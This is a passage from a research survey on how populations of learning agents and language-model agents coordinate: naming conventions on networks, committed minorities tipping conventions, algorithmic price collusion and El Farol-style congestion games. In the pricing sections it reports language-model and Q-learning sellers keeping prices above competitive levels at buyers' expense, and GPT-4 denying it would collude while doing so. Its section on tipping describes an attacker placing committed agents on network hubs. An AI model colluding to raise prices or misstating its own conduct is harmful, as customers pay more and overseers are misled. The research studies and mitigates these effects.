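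An agent without an outside link always matches and earns 100 per encounter. An agent with one outside link matches two of its three partners and averages 50. If it switched to the other cluster's name, it would match only one partner and average 0. Any agent would earn less by switching alone, so the split is a strict Nash equilibrium. About 83 per cent of encounters are matches, although the population is evenly divided. If all eight agents could meet one another, each would match three of the other seven by keeping its name and four by switching, so the split would not last.

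A ring gives a different result. Suppose twelve agents each have two neighbours, and the first six use A while the rest use B. Again, 83 per cent of encounters are matches. But an agent at the border has one neighbour of each kind and averages 25 points with either name. The borders therefore drift at random until they meet and one name disappears. The wait grows roughly with the square of the distance between the borders, so a long ring can stay divided for a very long time. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this slow merging in the minimal naming game. It also cites an experiment in which human groups agreed on a name when everyone could meet, but not on a one-dimensional lattice or a random network with four links per person.

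### How a local foothold spreads

In the stag hunt, the border between stag and hare hunters moves only toward the stag hunters. An agent on a ring with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour averages a payoff of 2 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so it hunts hare. If two adjacent agents in an all-stag ring switch to hare by mistake, each has a hare neighbour, so both keep hunting hare, and the agents on either side switch too. Without further mistakes, all the agents in a ring of 100 are hunting hare after 49 rounds.

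At an error rate of 5 per cent, some pair of neighbours makes this mistake in the same round about once every five rounds. When agents respond to the whole population rather than just their neighbours, the same switch takes hundreds of billions of rounds.

In the model in Ellison's (1993) *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run with or without a network, but local interaction can bring it about quickly even in a very large population. Local interaction should therefore speed up the spread of an option that has an advantage where groups using different options meet, and prolong a division between equally good options. All names in a naming game have the same payoff, but a language model's bias toward some names could give them such an advantage.

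### When does longer memory help?

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ten letters to choose from, with the same points for matches and mismatches. They used eight fixed networks with three links per agent and memories of 2, 5 or 10 encounters. They ran each of the 24 combinations 18 times, for 432 runs. Each run lasted 1,600 encounters, or about 200 choices per agent.

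The study calls four of the networks decentralised and the other four centralised. Every agent has three links, so no agent in a "centralised" network is better connected than the rest. These networks mostly consist of tight clusters with long paths between them, so "clustered" describes them better. The table shows how often agents matched in the last 50 encounters and how long a run took to settle. A run had settled once the number of letters in use stayed no more than half a letter above its final average.

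| Memory | Matches, decentralised | Matches, clustered | Encounters to settle, decentralised | Encounters to settle, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

With longer memory, populations settled more slowly in decentralised networks and faster in clustered ones. A population can settle without agreeing, and longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network. Clustered networks kept more letters than decentralised ones. With a memory of ten, the clusters quickly committed to their own letters and stopped changing. With a memory of two, agents probably forgot their neighbours' choices too soon to commit, which gave the clusters more time to merge. Some of the divisions might have faded if the runs had lasted longer.

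In all eight networks, agents that connected different parts of the network matched less often than the others, as did the agents with an outside link in the two-cluster example. The gap was larger with a memory of 5 or 10 than with 2, presumably because connecting agents with longer memories remembered more conflicting choices.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed 240 of the recorded memories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and both chose the same letter as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. Similar results with those models are therefore plausible, but small differences in response can add up in a population, as they did with Q and M.

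Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested agents that remembered 0, 3 or 10 encounters, mostly in groups of ten that chose among ten nonsense words for 200 rounds. They used six models with 1.1 to 32 billion weights (TinyLlama, Yi-1.5 and four Qwen models). More than a thousand runs used copies of a single model, and more than a thousand used mixtures. When copies of one model met at random, none of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement, while all 90 runs with memory reached full agreement at least briefly.

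The effect of extending memory beyond three encounters depended on the model. TinyLlama populations ended in agreement in eight of nine runs with a memory of three and in all nine with a memory of ten. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the number of runs ending in agreement fell from five to one. In each of 72 runs with memory under several pairing rules, its populations reached full agreement and then lost it, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost it in only three of 72.

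One reason may be that the smaller model gives too much weight to its latest encounter. When two older records favoured one word and the newest record favoured another, the smaller model preferred the word from the newest record in 91.6 per cent of tests, compared with 25.0 per cent for the larger model.

What agents remember also affects whether they agree. When Saab and Abdallah hid the partners' words in the record but left the agent's own words, the outcomes and the rewards, no round in four set-ups ended in full agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play, which predicts a partner's next choice from past choices, described their agents better than a rule of repeating whatever had earned the most reward. This makes sense in a game with ten options, because an agent penalized for a mismatch learns that its own choice failed, but it must see the partner's choice to learn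 what would have worked.

### Contact between groups

Saab and Abdallah had a program choose new pairs of agents each round instead of using a fixed network. In some conditions, the program chose pairs by comparing the probabilities that the models had given to the ten words in the previous round. Under one rule, only agents with similar probabilities could meet, so groups whose probabilities diverged could no longer interact. In populations that mixed four models, 21 of 189 runs under this rule ended in agreement, and none stayed in full agreement for the last 20 rounds. All 21 came from one of the three random seeds, so even these depended heavily on chance.

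The similarity rule also left some agents without a partner for long periods. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the 189 runs with the same agents active in each round but random partners, and 31 runs ended in agreement. When they also chose the participants at random, keeping only the number of pairs the same, 78 did. In a third test, everyone had a partner in every round, but the program made the pairs as similar as possible. None of those 27 runs reached full agreement. Separation between groups alone can keep a population divided, and uneven participation makes agreement even harder.

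Contact between groups does not guarantee agreement, however. One population contained six Qwen agents, two TinyLlama agents and two Yi agents. Under three rules that brought different groups together, the Yi agents always ended up using one word and the other agents another. Under each rule, the Yi agents met agents using a different word more than a thousand times, but adopted that word no more than 3 per cent of the time. Copies of Yi usually agreed easily when they interacted only with each other.

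When a question has a right answer, contact between agents can also spread errors. Saab and Abdallah gave groups of six Qwen agents 100 multiple-choice questions that the model was especially uncertain about. When agents were paired at random, groups agreed on the right answer in 13.8 per cent of runs and on a wrong one in 27.8 per cent. Under the similarity rule, these figures fell to 8.0 and 18.0 per cent. Individual agents were right about a third of the time in both cases.

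### Agreement on large networks

Passaro and colleagues studied populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They reused the lookup tables that Flint and colleagues had made from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with the same eleven pairs of words and a memory of five encounters. They ran each combination of conditions 1,000 times, except those with 100,000 agents, which they ran 300 times.

One study compared full mixing with three random networks. In the first, every agent has exactly four links. In the second, links are spread almost as evenly, with an average of 4.8 per agent. The third averages 8.6 links per agent and includes hubs, which have far more links than most agents, up to 100 in a network of 10,000.

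For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest with full mixing and slowest when each agent had four links, which took up to 12 times as long. Adding a few more links removed most of the delay. With 16 links per agent, QwQ populations took at most 1.8 times as long as with full mixing. Llama populations did not follow this pattern and agreed faster on sparse networks for some word pairs.

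Apart from two Llama word pairs, every combination of model and word pair reached agreement in every run. Several differences in design may explain why the 16 Gemini agents stayed divided. Large random networks contain few of the tight clusters in which local letters survived. Their agents also chose between two words instead of ten, and the models' biases could give one word an advantage at the borders. The Gemini agents also had less time to agree. Their runs stopped after the equivalent of 100 population rounds, while the slowest word pairs on the network with hubs had median agreement times of up to 281.

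Lasting neighbours can also make agreement possible. With full mixing, these Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", but they always did on the two networks with evenly spread links. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every encounter, agreement on this pair disappeared. On the network with hubs, the same reshuffling sped up agreement for most other word pairs, by a median of 14 per cent. It probably broke up local agreements that conflicted with the rest of the population, as random partners did in the experiments by Saab and Abdallah.

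The "old" and "young" result shows that fixed neighbours were necessary, but the mechanism is unclear. With full mixing, neither word was securely stable, so whichever word was dominant, occasional uses of the other could spread. Fixed neighbours may have confined these deviations to the same few agents.

In two of the 42 other combinations, both with GPT-4o, the network changed which word won. For example, "tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of runs with full mixing, while "short" won at least 94.5 per cent when every agent had four links. In Ellison's model, fixed payoffs determine which action advances at a border. But a language model's preference also depends on its memory, and the network changes which memories are common.

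### Which networks are easiest to tip?

Passaro and colleagues also measured the critical mass of committed agents in populations of 10,000. On the two networks where agents have unequal numbers of links, they placed the committed agents in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions. The table shows medians across all models, word pairs and directions of change. The last column is an estimate, not taken from the study, of how often an ordinary agent's partner is committed, based on the distribution of links.

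| Network | Position of committed agents | Critical mass | Committed share of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hubs | Best connected | 2.6% | about 16% |
| With hubs | Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| With hubs | Least connected | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Nearly even | Best connected | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | about 13% |
| Nearly even | Least connected | 15.4% | about 13% |

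On the network with hubs, an attacker who controls the best-connected agents needs only about a sixth as many as one who controls randomly placed agents. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 links each, more than six times the average. The last column barely changes with position, so the hubs' influence seems to come almost entirely from how often they interact. An agent that isn't a hub but interacts six times as often as others might be just as influential.

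When committed agents were placed at random, sparse networks made conventions easier to overturn for GPT-4o and Phi-4. For Phi-4's strong conventions, the median critical mass fell from 28.8 per cent with full mixing to 12.8 per cent with four links per agent. Repeated exposure to the new word is a likely reason. If 13 per cent of agents are committed, about one in twelve of the others has at least two committed agents among its four neighbours, so at least half of its encounters involve the new word for as long as the attack lasts. With full mixing, a run of meetings with committed agents soon ends. In the sparse network, agents that switch then influence their own neighbours, as the two mistaken hare hunters did on the ring.

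The other two models were less consistent. The four-link network reduced QwQ-32B's median critical mass for weak conventions from 23.0 to 7.0 per cent but made little difference for strong ones. It raised Llama's median for strong conventions from 23.7 to 30.7 per cent. A test with full mixing can therefore overstate or understate how robust a convention will be on a network.

Populations withstand a brief disturbance more easily than a permanent minority. Saab and Abdallah ran 84 populations that had already agreed on a word and, in 72 of them, put a conflicting record into the memories of 10 to 50 per cent of the agents for ten rounds. Agreement broke down temporarily in all 36 populations where this record was the most recent in memory, but in only 10 of the 36 where it was the oldest. Every population later returned to its original word. However, agents in these tests met at random or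 across groups, so a new word had no isolated cluster in which to survive.

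## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

In the naming game, every agent gains from agreement, but each seller wants its rival to charge a high price while it charges slightly less. If sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high despite this incentive, customers pay more. Pricing is the most studied case of repeated interaction between learning agents with opposed interests. Simulated sellers often end up with high prices, but researchers disagree about what keeps them high.

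### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period both set a price at the same time, then see both prices and their own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Most of the studies below use the same demand formula, in which firm 1 sells

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units at prices p₁ and p₂. This is a softmax like the one Q-learners use to choose actions. Most buyers pick the cheaper product, some prefer the dearer one, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying neither.

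In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.338 from each. Two separate firms can't hold that price in a single round, because if one charges 1.92, the other earns the most by charging about 1.66. The firm with the lower price then earns 0.412, and the other earns 0.201.

As the folk theorem implies, repetition makes higher prices possible. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 until one of them cuts its price, then charge 1.47 forever. Cutting does not pay if the weight of the future, δ, is at least

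(0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39.

Simulations usually set the discount factor δ at 0.95, which is high enough that a threat of retaliation could easily sustain the monopoly price, but learning programs may or may not find such a threat.

Researchers measure the outcome with a profit index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit index is 0 in the single-round equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly level. Some studies apply the same formula to prices, which gives lower numbers because profit changes little near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.775, for example, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is about 0.86. The profit index also falls when prices rise so far above the monopoly level that customers leave, so a low profit index does not always mean that firms are competing.

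### Two Q-learners and a forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learners play this game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, describe the set-up. Each learner chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered both firms' last prices. There are 225 such pairs of prices, so each learner's table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit r, the learner changed one entry:

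Q(s, a) → Q(s, a) + α[r + δ × (highest entry in the new situation) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α was 0.15. At first both learners often chose prices at random, but the probability of a random choice then shrank towards zero. The term with δ, which does not appear in the version for games without memory, can give an immediately profitable price cut a low estimated value if the cut leads to a situation in which the rival charges less. A learner can therefore learn to avoid price cuts that the rival would punish, without having any concept of a threat.

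The learners reached an average profit index of 0.85, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could communicate only through prices. Calvano and colleagues then forced one learner to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival lowered its price in response, and both prices later returned to their old level.

The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment. That interpretation is much of why the result mattered in competition policy, since a high price maintained by retaliation looks far more like a cartel than one that two programs reached by chance.

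### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents in the same market. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent read its goal, its cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It did not know the demand formula and was not told that its competitor was a program.

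The researchers compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". P2 instead suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

In 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the competitive level. With P2 they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the average profit corresponds to an index of about 0.55. P1 led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. When Fish and colleagues asked P1 agents whether a lower price sells more, they consistently said yes, so P2's inclusion of that fact doesn't explain the gap.

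In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit corresponds to an index of only 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would score about 0.89, so these firms must often have charged different prices or gone above the monopoly price.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from P1 agents.

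To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The agents then set prices 0.039 higher on average than in the original run, a small effect compared with the monopoly mark-up over cost of 0.925. Erasing the insights might have raised prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers did the same with sentences about undercutting, so erasure alone can't explain both changes.

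The evidence that agents retaliated is weaker. When a rival changed its price, a P1 agent moved its own price in the same direction the next period, by about a tenth as much. A P2 agent moved its price by only about a fiftieth as much. Roughly half of any change in a P1 agent's own price carried over to the next period. Fish and colleagues call these patterns consistent with reward and punishment.

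The average response looks too mild to deter price cuts, though. If both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a single period, the demand formula above implies that it gains about 0.028 and would lose only about 0.011 in later periods from the P1 response. Agents may react more strongly to a large or sudden cut than this average suggests. Fear of a price war can also keep prices up, whether or not the rival would start one.

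### Retaliation, or a failure to find better replies?

Critics of the retaliation account point out that learning programs can reach high prices without punishing anyone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso review this work. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from algorithms that could not punish a rival. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated agents concerned only with immediate profit. These agents reached competitive prices if they also learned what their other possible prices would have earned, and high prices arose when they did not evaluate those alternatives.

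In their 2023 reply, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, Calvano and colleagues accepted that some high prices are spurious, for example when a learner starts with overly optimistic estimates. But they classified their own result as genuine because the learners responded to price cuts and because the outcome depended on how much the learners valued future profit.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the retaliation account on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, which they trained for two million periods before switching learning off. The results supported the original finding. After one firm was forced to undercut the other, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.775 to about the competitive level, and 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier pattern. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average, it gained the deviating firm 0.035 in the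 period of the undercut and cost it 0.208 afterwards.

They then forced one learner to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period. This helps the rival, yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price much as it had after being undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same pattern. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, but it does not refute the retaliation account, because an equilibrium strategy may punish every departure from the agreed price, including increases.

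The return to high prices is also ambiguous. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same price or cycle of prices. This pattern's basin of attraction therefore included every situation, and the pair would have returned to it after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their pivotal test. But a scheme that punishes once and then forgives would also return from every situation, so a single basin is compatible with retaliation too.

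Their calculation of best replies is stronger evidence. Once a partner's rule is fixed, its reaction to every pair of prices is predictable, so a computer can work out the most profitable plan against it. Such a plan raised a learner's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both learners were already playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the two findings are compatible because the earlier check covered only one-step changes, while their calculation allowed a learner to keep deviating.

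The high prices therefore persist because of the rules the agents have learned, even though they have an incentive to price differently. This is probably because the agents visit only a narrow set of situations once random exploration fades. Their estimates for all other situations rest on a few early samples or on the starting values, so they don't discover profitable plans that pass through several unfamiliar situations.

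The learned behaviour also depends heavily on the partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen learners from different runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two learners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The researchers averaged over all 225 starting situations, so most tests began away from that price, and the new partners had no shared way to return to it. In a further test against a grim-trigger program, which keeps cooperating until its partner undercuts it, 77 per cent of learners undercut it within four periods.

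Calvano and colleagues had also paired their learners with new partners, but with learning switched on. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. They concluded that the coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair. Conventions are also specific to the groups that hold them, so failure to coordinate with a stranger doesn't prove that the original partners never deterred each other.

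A study by Eschenbaum and colleagues, which bears more directly on that question, also found that re-matched learners returned to competitive prices on average. But when each learner could remember only its own last price, prices stayed high after a change of partner. A frozen learner with that memory cannot punish a rival's price cut because it cannot see it. Something other than retaliation must therefore keep prices up in this variant.

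The results support a limited form of deterrence. Undercutting for one period usually brings a loss, but little deters a seller that can plan several steps ahead. One limit of the audit is that its main population trained for a fixed time, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until the learners' preferred prices had been stable for 100,000 periods. Only five pairs were trained by that stricter rule. Their average gain from a best reply was 10.4 per cent, smaller than in the main population but still well above zero.

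The same question arises in financial markets. Fish and colleagues cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), *AI-powered trading, algorithmic collusion, and price efficiency*, in which speculators that traded with Q-learning could sustain profits above the competitive level. High profits alone can't show whether such traders deter one another from competing or merely fail to find better trades.

### From a million periods to 300

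An early objection to the simulations was that Q-learning is far too slow for real markets. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) puts the learning time in the original experiment at about a million periods. If prices change once an hour, as they do on average at German petrol stations, learning would take more than a century.

The table of 3,375 entries causes much of the delay. Visiting each entry 20 times would take 67,500 periods if the learners chose prices purely at random. But learners can't discover cooperation while their rivals choose at random, because a rival that ignores past prices neither rewards a high price nor punishes a low one. So they need long stretches in which both mostly use what they have learned.

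Frick tested a newer method called soft actor-critic. One neural network estimates how profitable any price would be in any situation, and a second network uses these estimates to choose prices. Trying one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the method can explore less in situations where the best choice is already clear. The learners could set any price within a range instead of choosing from a list.

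Across 100 runs of 50,000 periods, the profit index averaged about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Two firms picking prices at random from the same range would score higher than that average, so the learners' responses matter more than their profits here. Frick forced each learner to make the most profitable single-period price cut. The cut did not pay in 36 per cent of these tests. In the rest, the gain was typically a few thousandths or hundredths of a per cent.

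The 36 per cent is hard to interpret as growth in collusion, because the figure was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. A firm near the single-round equilibrium has little to gain from cutting its price anyway. The later result is more interesting because prices were higher by then, but Frick did not calculate the kind of best reply that proved so profitable against Q-learners.

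In the run that Frick examined most closely, the learners' prices had two stable levels, one above the monopoly price and one near the competitive price. Prices drifted back up after a small cut but fell to the lower level after a large one. Most Q-learning pairs have only one stable outcome and return to it after any cut. This run looks more like a threat, because a large enough cut lowers prices permanently.

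| Sellers | Periods | Time at one period per hour | Average profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Calvano and colleagues | about 1,000,000 | 114 years | 0.85 |
| Soft actor-critic, Frick | 50,000 | 5.7 years | about 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1, Fish and colleagues | 300 | 12.5 days | 0.43 |

Language models are much faster because they were trained before they entered the market. Speed also isn't evidence of how an algorithm keeps prices high. Frick mentions another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, that passed an index of 0.8 in about 5,000 periods, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did, so any competitor that noticed could have exploited it.

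Realism has improved less than speed. Frick kept the original assumptions of identical firms, steady demand, constant costs and no new competitors. Fish and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions, and their GPT-4 agents still reached prices above the single-round equilibrium when demand varied at random or one firm's product was better.

### More sellers and different models

Retaliation must be a stronger deterrent when there are more sellers, because a firm that undercuts can take customers from several rivals at once. With four firms and the same demand parameters, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. A single firm that undercuts the others can raise its profit from 0.20 to about 0.36, and grim trigger deters it only if δ is at least 0.56, compared with 0.39 for two firms.

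As expected, the average profit index for Frick's learners fell as the number of firms grew, from about 0.3 with two firms to 0.25 with three. With four firms it was lower still, and it took the learners about 100,000 periods to reach prices at which a sizeable share of price cuts became unprofitable.

For language models, the choice of model can matter far more. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four agents in a market for 200 periods. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The prompt was a shortened form of P1. Each mixed market had either two agents from each of two models or one agent from each of the four. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods of 20 runs. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 periods.

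| Models in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
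| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT-only market shows why the profit index should be read alongside prices. Its score is below zero because prices in most runs drifted far above the monopoly level and sellers lost customers. Buyers were worse off than under a monopoly.

Opening prices explain much of the rest. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models nearly stopped changing their prices. In four Gemini-only runs, though, prices stayed at 3.00. Markets with Gemini tended to start at higher prices and therefore end at higher prices, while DeepSeek's frequent early cuts pulled prices down.

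Lee found little sign of retaliation once prices had settled. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. Claude agents did so only 18 per cent of the time. The high prices in these markets seem to have lasted mainly because the agents had stopped changing them.

DeepSeek agents benefited from this. In their shared market, they charged about six cents less than the Gemini agents and scored 0.87 on the profit index, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when one GPT-4 agent used P1 and the other used P2, with the P1 agent charging more and the P2 agent earning more. The seller that keeps prices high is not necessarily the one that profits most, which complicates assigning legal responsibility.

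In Lee's results, DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of their notes and Claude agents in only 4 per cent, yet Claude markets had much higher prices. The GPT-4 experiment showed that a sentence about avoiding price wars can raise prices within one model, but when different models are compared, frequent mentions may just mean that a price war is under way.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The market with all four models was the clearest exception, at 0.02. The effects for particular pairs are tentative, since none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The ranking may differ for larger models, or for the same models with more reasoning.

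### Can anything bring prices down?

If retaliation sustains high prices, one remedy is to stop sellers from learning it. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB that does this by changing the learning rule. It compares how a seller prices after its rival has kept its price up with how it prices after a cut. The difference between the two is the total variation distance,

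½ × the sum, over all prices, of the absolute difference in probability.

Suppose a seller charges 1.80 nine times out of ten after its rival holds its price, but only two times out of ten after its rival cuts it, and charges 1.50 the rest of the time. The distance is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In every period, CURB multiplies this distance by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the seller's reward. A seller that ignores its rival's last move gets no penalty, because its distance is zero.

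The penalty alone does not rule out monopoly prices, because two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, incur no penalty. CURB therefore also trains each learner on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

With two Q-learners, the full method reduced the profit index from 0.88 to 0.003 at λ = 0.2. A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect, and 0.1 had a partial one. The payoffs may explain these differences. Each firm earns 0.115 more per period at the monopoly price than under competition. If the learners' rewards are on that scale, a λ of 0.1 subtracts at most 0.1 per period, so a firm could still gain from even a fully retaliatory rule. At 0.2, the penalty can exceed the whole gain. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero.

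Both parts of the method were necessary. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone left it almost unchanged. This result fits both the retaliation account and the account in which the learners merely overlooked profitable undercutting. The invented experiences include only a simple undercut, which the audit also found to be unprofitable against a partner that reacts. They do not include the longer plans that would have been profitable, so the learners could still have overlooked those.

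Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two sellers and a large enough λ, no equilibrium that depends on punishment can be a resting point of learning. They do not prove that prices will be competitive, and they assume that Q-learning can be interpreted as retaliation. Their method might have less effect in markets like Lee's, where prices stayed high with little retaliation. A firm also has no reason to install a learning rule that lowers its own profit unless someone requires it.

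An online marketplace could act without the sellers' consent. For comparison, Sivachandran and Paleja tested a rule that uses current prices to decide which seller customers see, and another that also uses past prices. Learners trained under these rules and then returned to the ordinary market had profit indices of 0.07 and 0.04, respectively. Another remedy, suggested in the audit, is to disrupt the pairs, for instance by introducing new competitors, but learners that keep learning can rebuild high prices with a new partner.

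The evidence that instructions can stop language models from keeping prices high is discouraging. Fish and colleagues changed the prompt P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should weaken any threat of future punishment. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether it would help sellers collude, it answered no, so a merchant who checked this way would be falsely reassured.

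Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of language-model agents chose how much to produce of several goods. In this setting, firms often collude by dividing the market, with each withdrawing from a product in which the other has lower costs. Telling the agents in the prompt not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did.

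## What happens when agents compete for a scarce resource?

Agents in a naming game do best when they all make the same choice, but agents that share a road or a wireless channel do badly when they all try to use it at once. Every equilibrium in games of the second kind requires some agents to act differently from the rest, which may be hard for copies of a single language model.

### The El Farol problem

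*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the best-known example. Every week, 100 people decide separately whether to visit El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 people come, and all 100 know only how many came in past weeks.

If 59 people go and 41 stay at home, nobody gains by changing plans alone, because one more guest would make the bar too crowded. Each of the about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 59 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and nobody can work out from past attendance which group to join.

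Suppose 35 people came last week and everyone expects the same number again. All 100 then go. The next week they all expect 100 and stay at home, and the week after that they all go again. Attendance averages 50, but nobody has a good evening, because either everyone goes or no one does. Any forecast that everyone shares can turn out wrong because everyone acts on it.

Arthur therefore gave 100 simulated agents different sets of forecasting rules, such as "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as two weeks ago". Every week, each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. About 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60, although the mix of rules kept changing.

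*Shedding light on El Farol* objects that even agents with no intelligence can reach this average. If each person ignores the past and goes with a probability of 60 per cent, attendance also averages 60, and the bar is too crowded in about 54 per cent of weeks. How far attendance strays from its average is a better measure of how well the agents coordinate.

### The minority game

The physicists Challet and Zhang turned El Farol into a simpler game, in which an odd number of agents choose between two sides and those on the smaller side win a point. The agents see only which side won each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for each of the 2^m possible histories. Each agent receives two random tables at the start and always uses the one that would have won more points so far.

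With 101 agents, at most 50 can win, and random choice produces about 46 winners on average. Savit, Manuca and Riolo explain in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* why agents with a short memory do much worse. Suppose side 1 wins after a particular history. Every table that lists side 1 for that history gains a point. When the history next appears, an agent chooses side 0 only if both its tables list side 0, which is true of one agent in four. About 75 per cent of the agents therefore choose side 1 and lose, leaving about 25 winners. The tables that list side 0 then catch up in points, and the process starts again.

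The outcome depends on the ratio 2^m/N, where N is the number of agents and 2^m is the number of histories they can tell apart by remembering the last m rounds. When the ratio is small, many agents respond to the same history in the same way and crowd together. When it is very large, their tables have so little in common that they behave almost as if they chose at random. The group does best at a ratio of about 0.5, where it beats random choice because opposing responses partly cancel out. For 101 agents, the best memory was six rounds. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, notes that even then the agents fall short of the ideal split of 50 to 51 in every round.

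Adding agents therefore has a different effect than in the naming game, where chance matters less in a larger population. If the number of agents grows while their memory stays the same, the ratio falls, and a group that did better than random choice can then do worse. Below the critical ratio, the swings grow in proportion to the number of agents, so they don't average out.

### A warning on two roads

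Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads. A road used by n of N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. If each driver chose by coin flip, the average would be 60.8 minutes. Each agent remembered its own last five journeys and, in three of the four conditions, read a daily broadcast.

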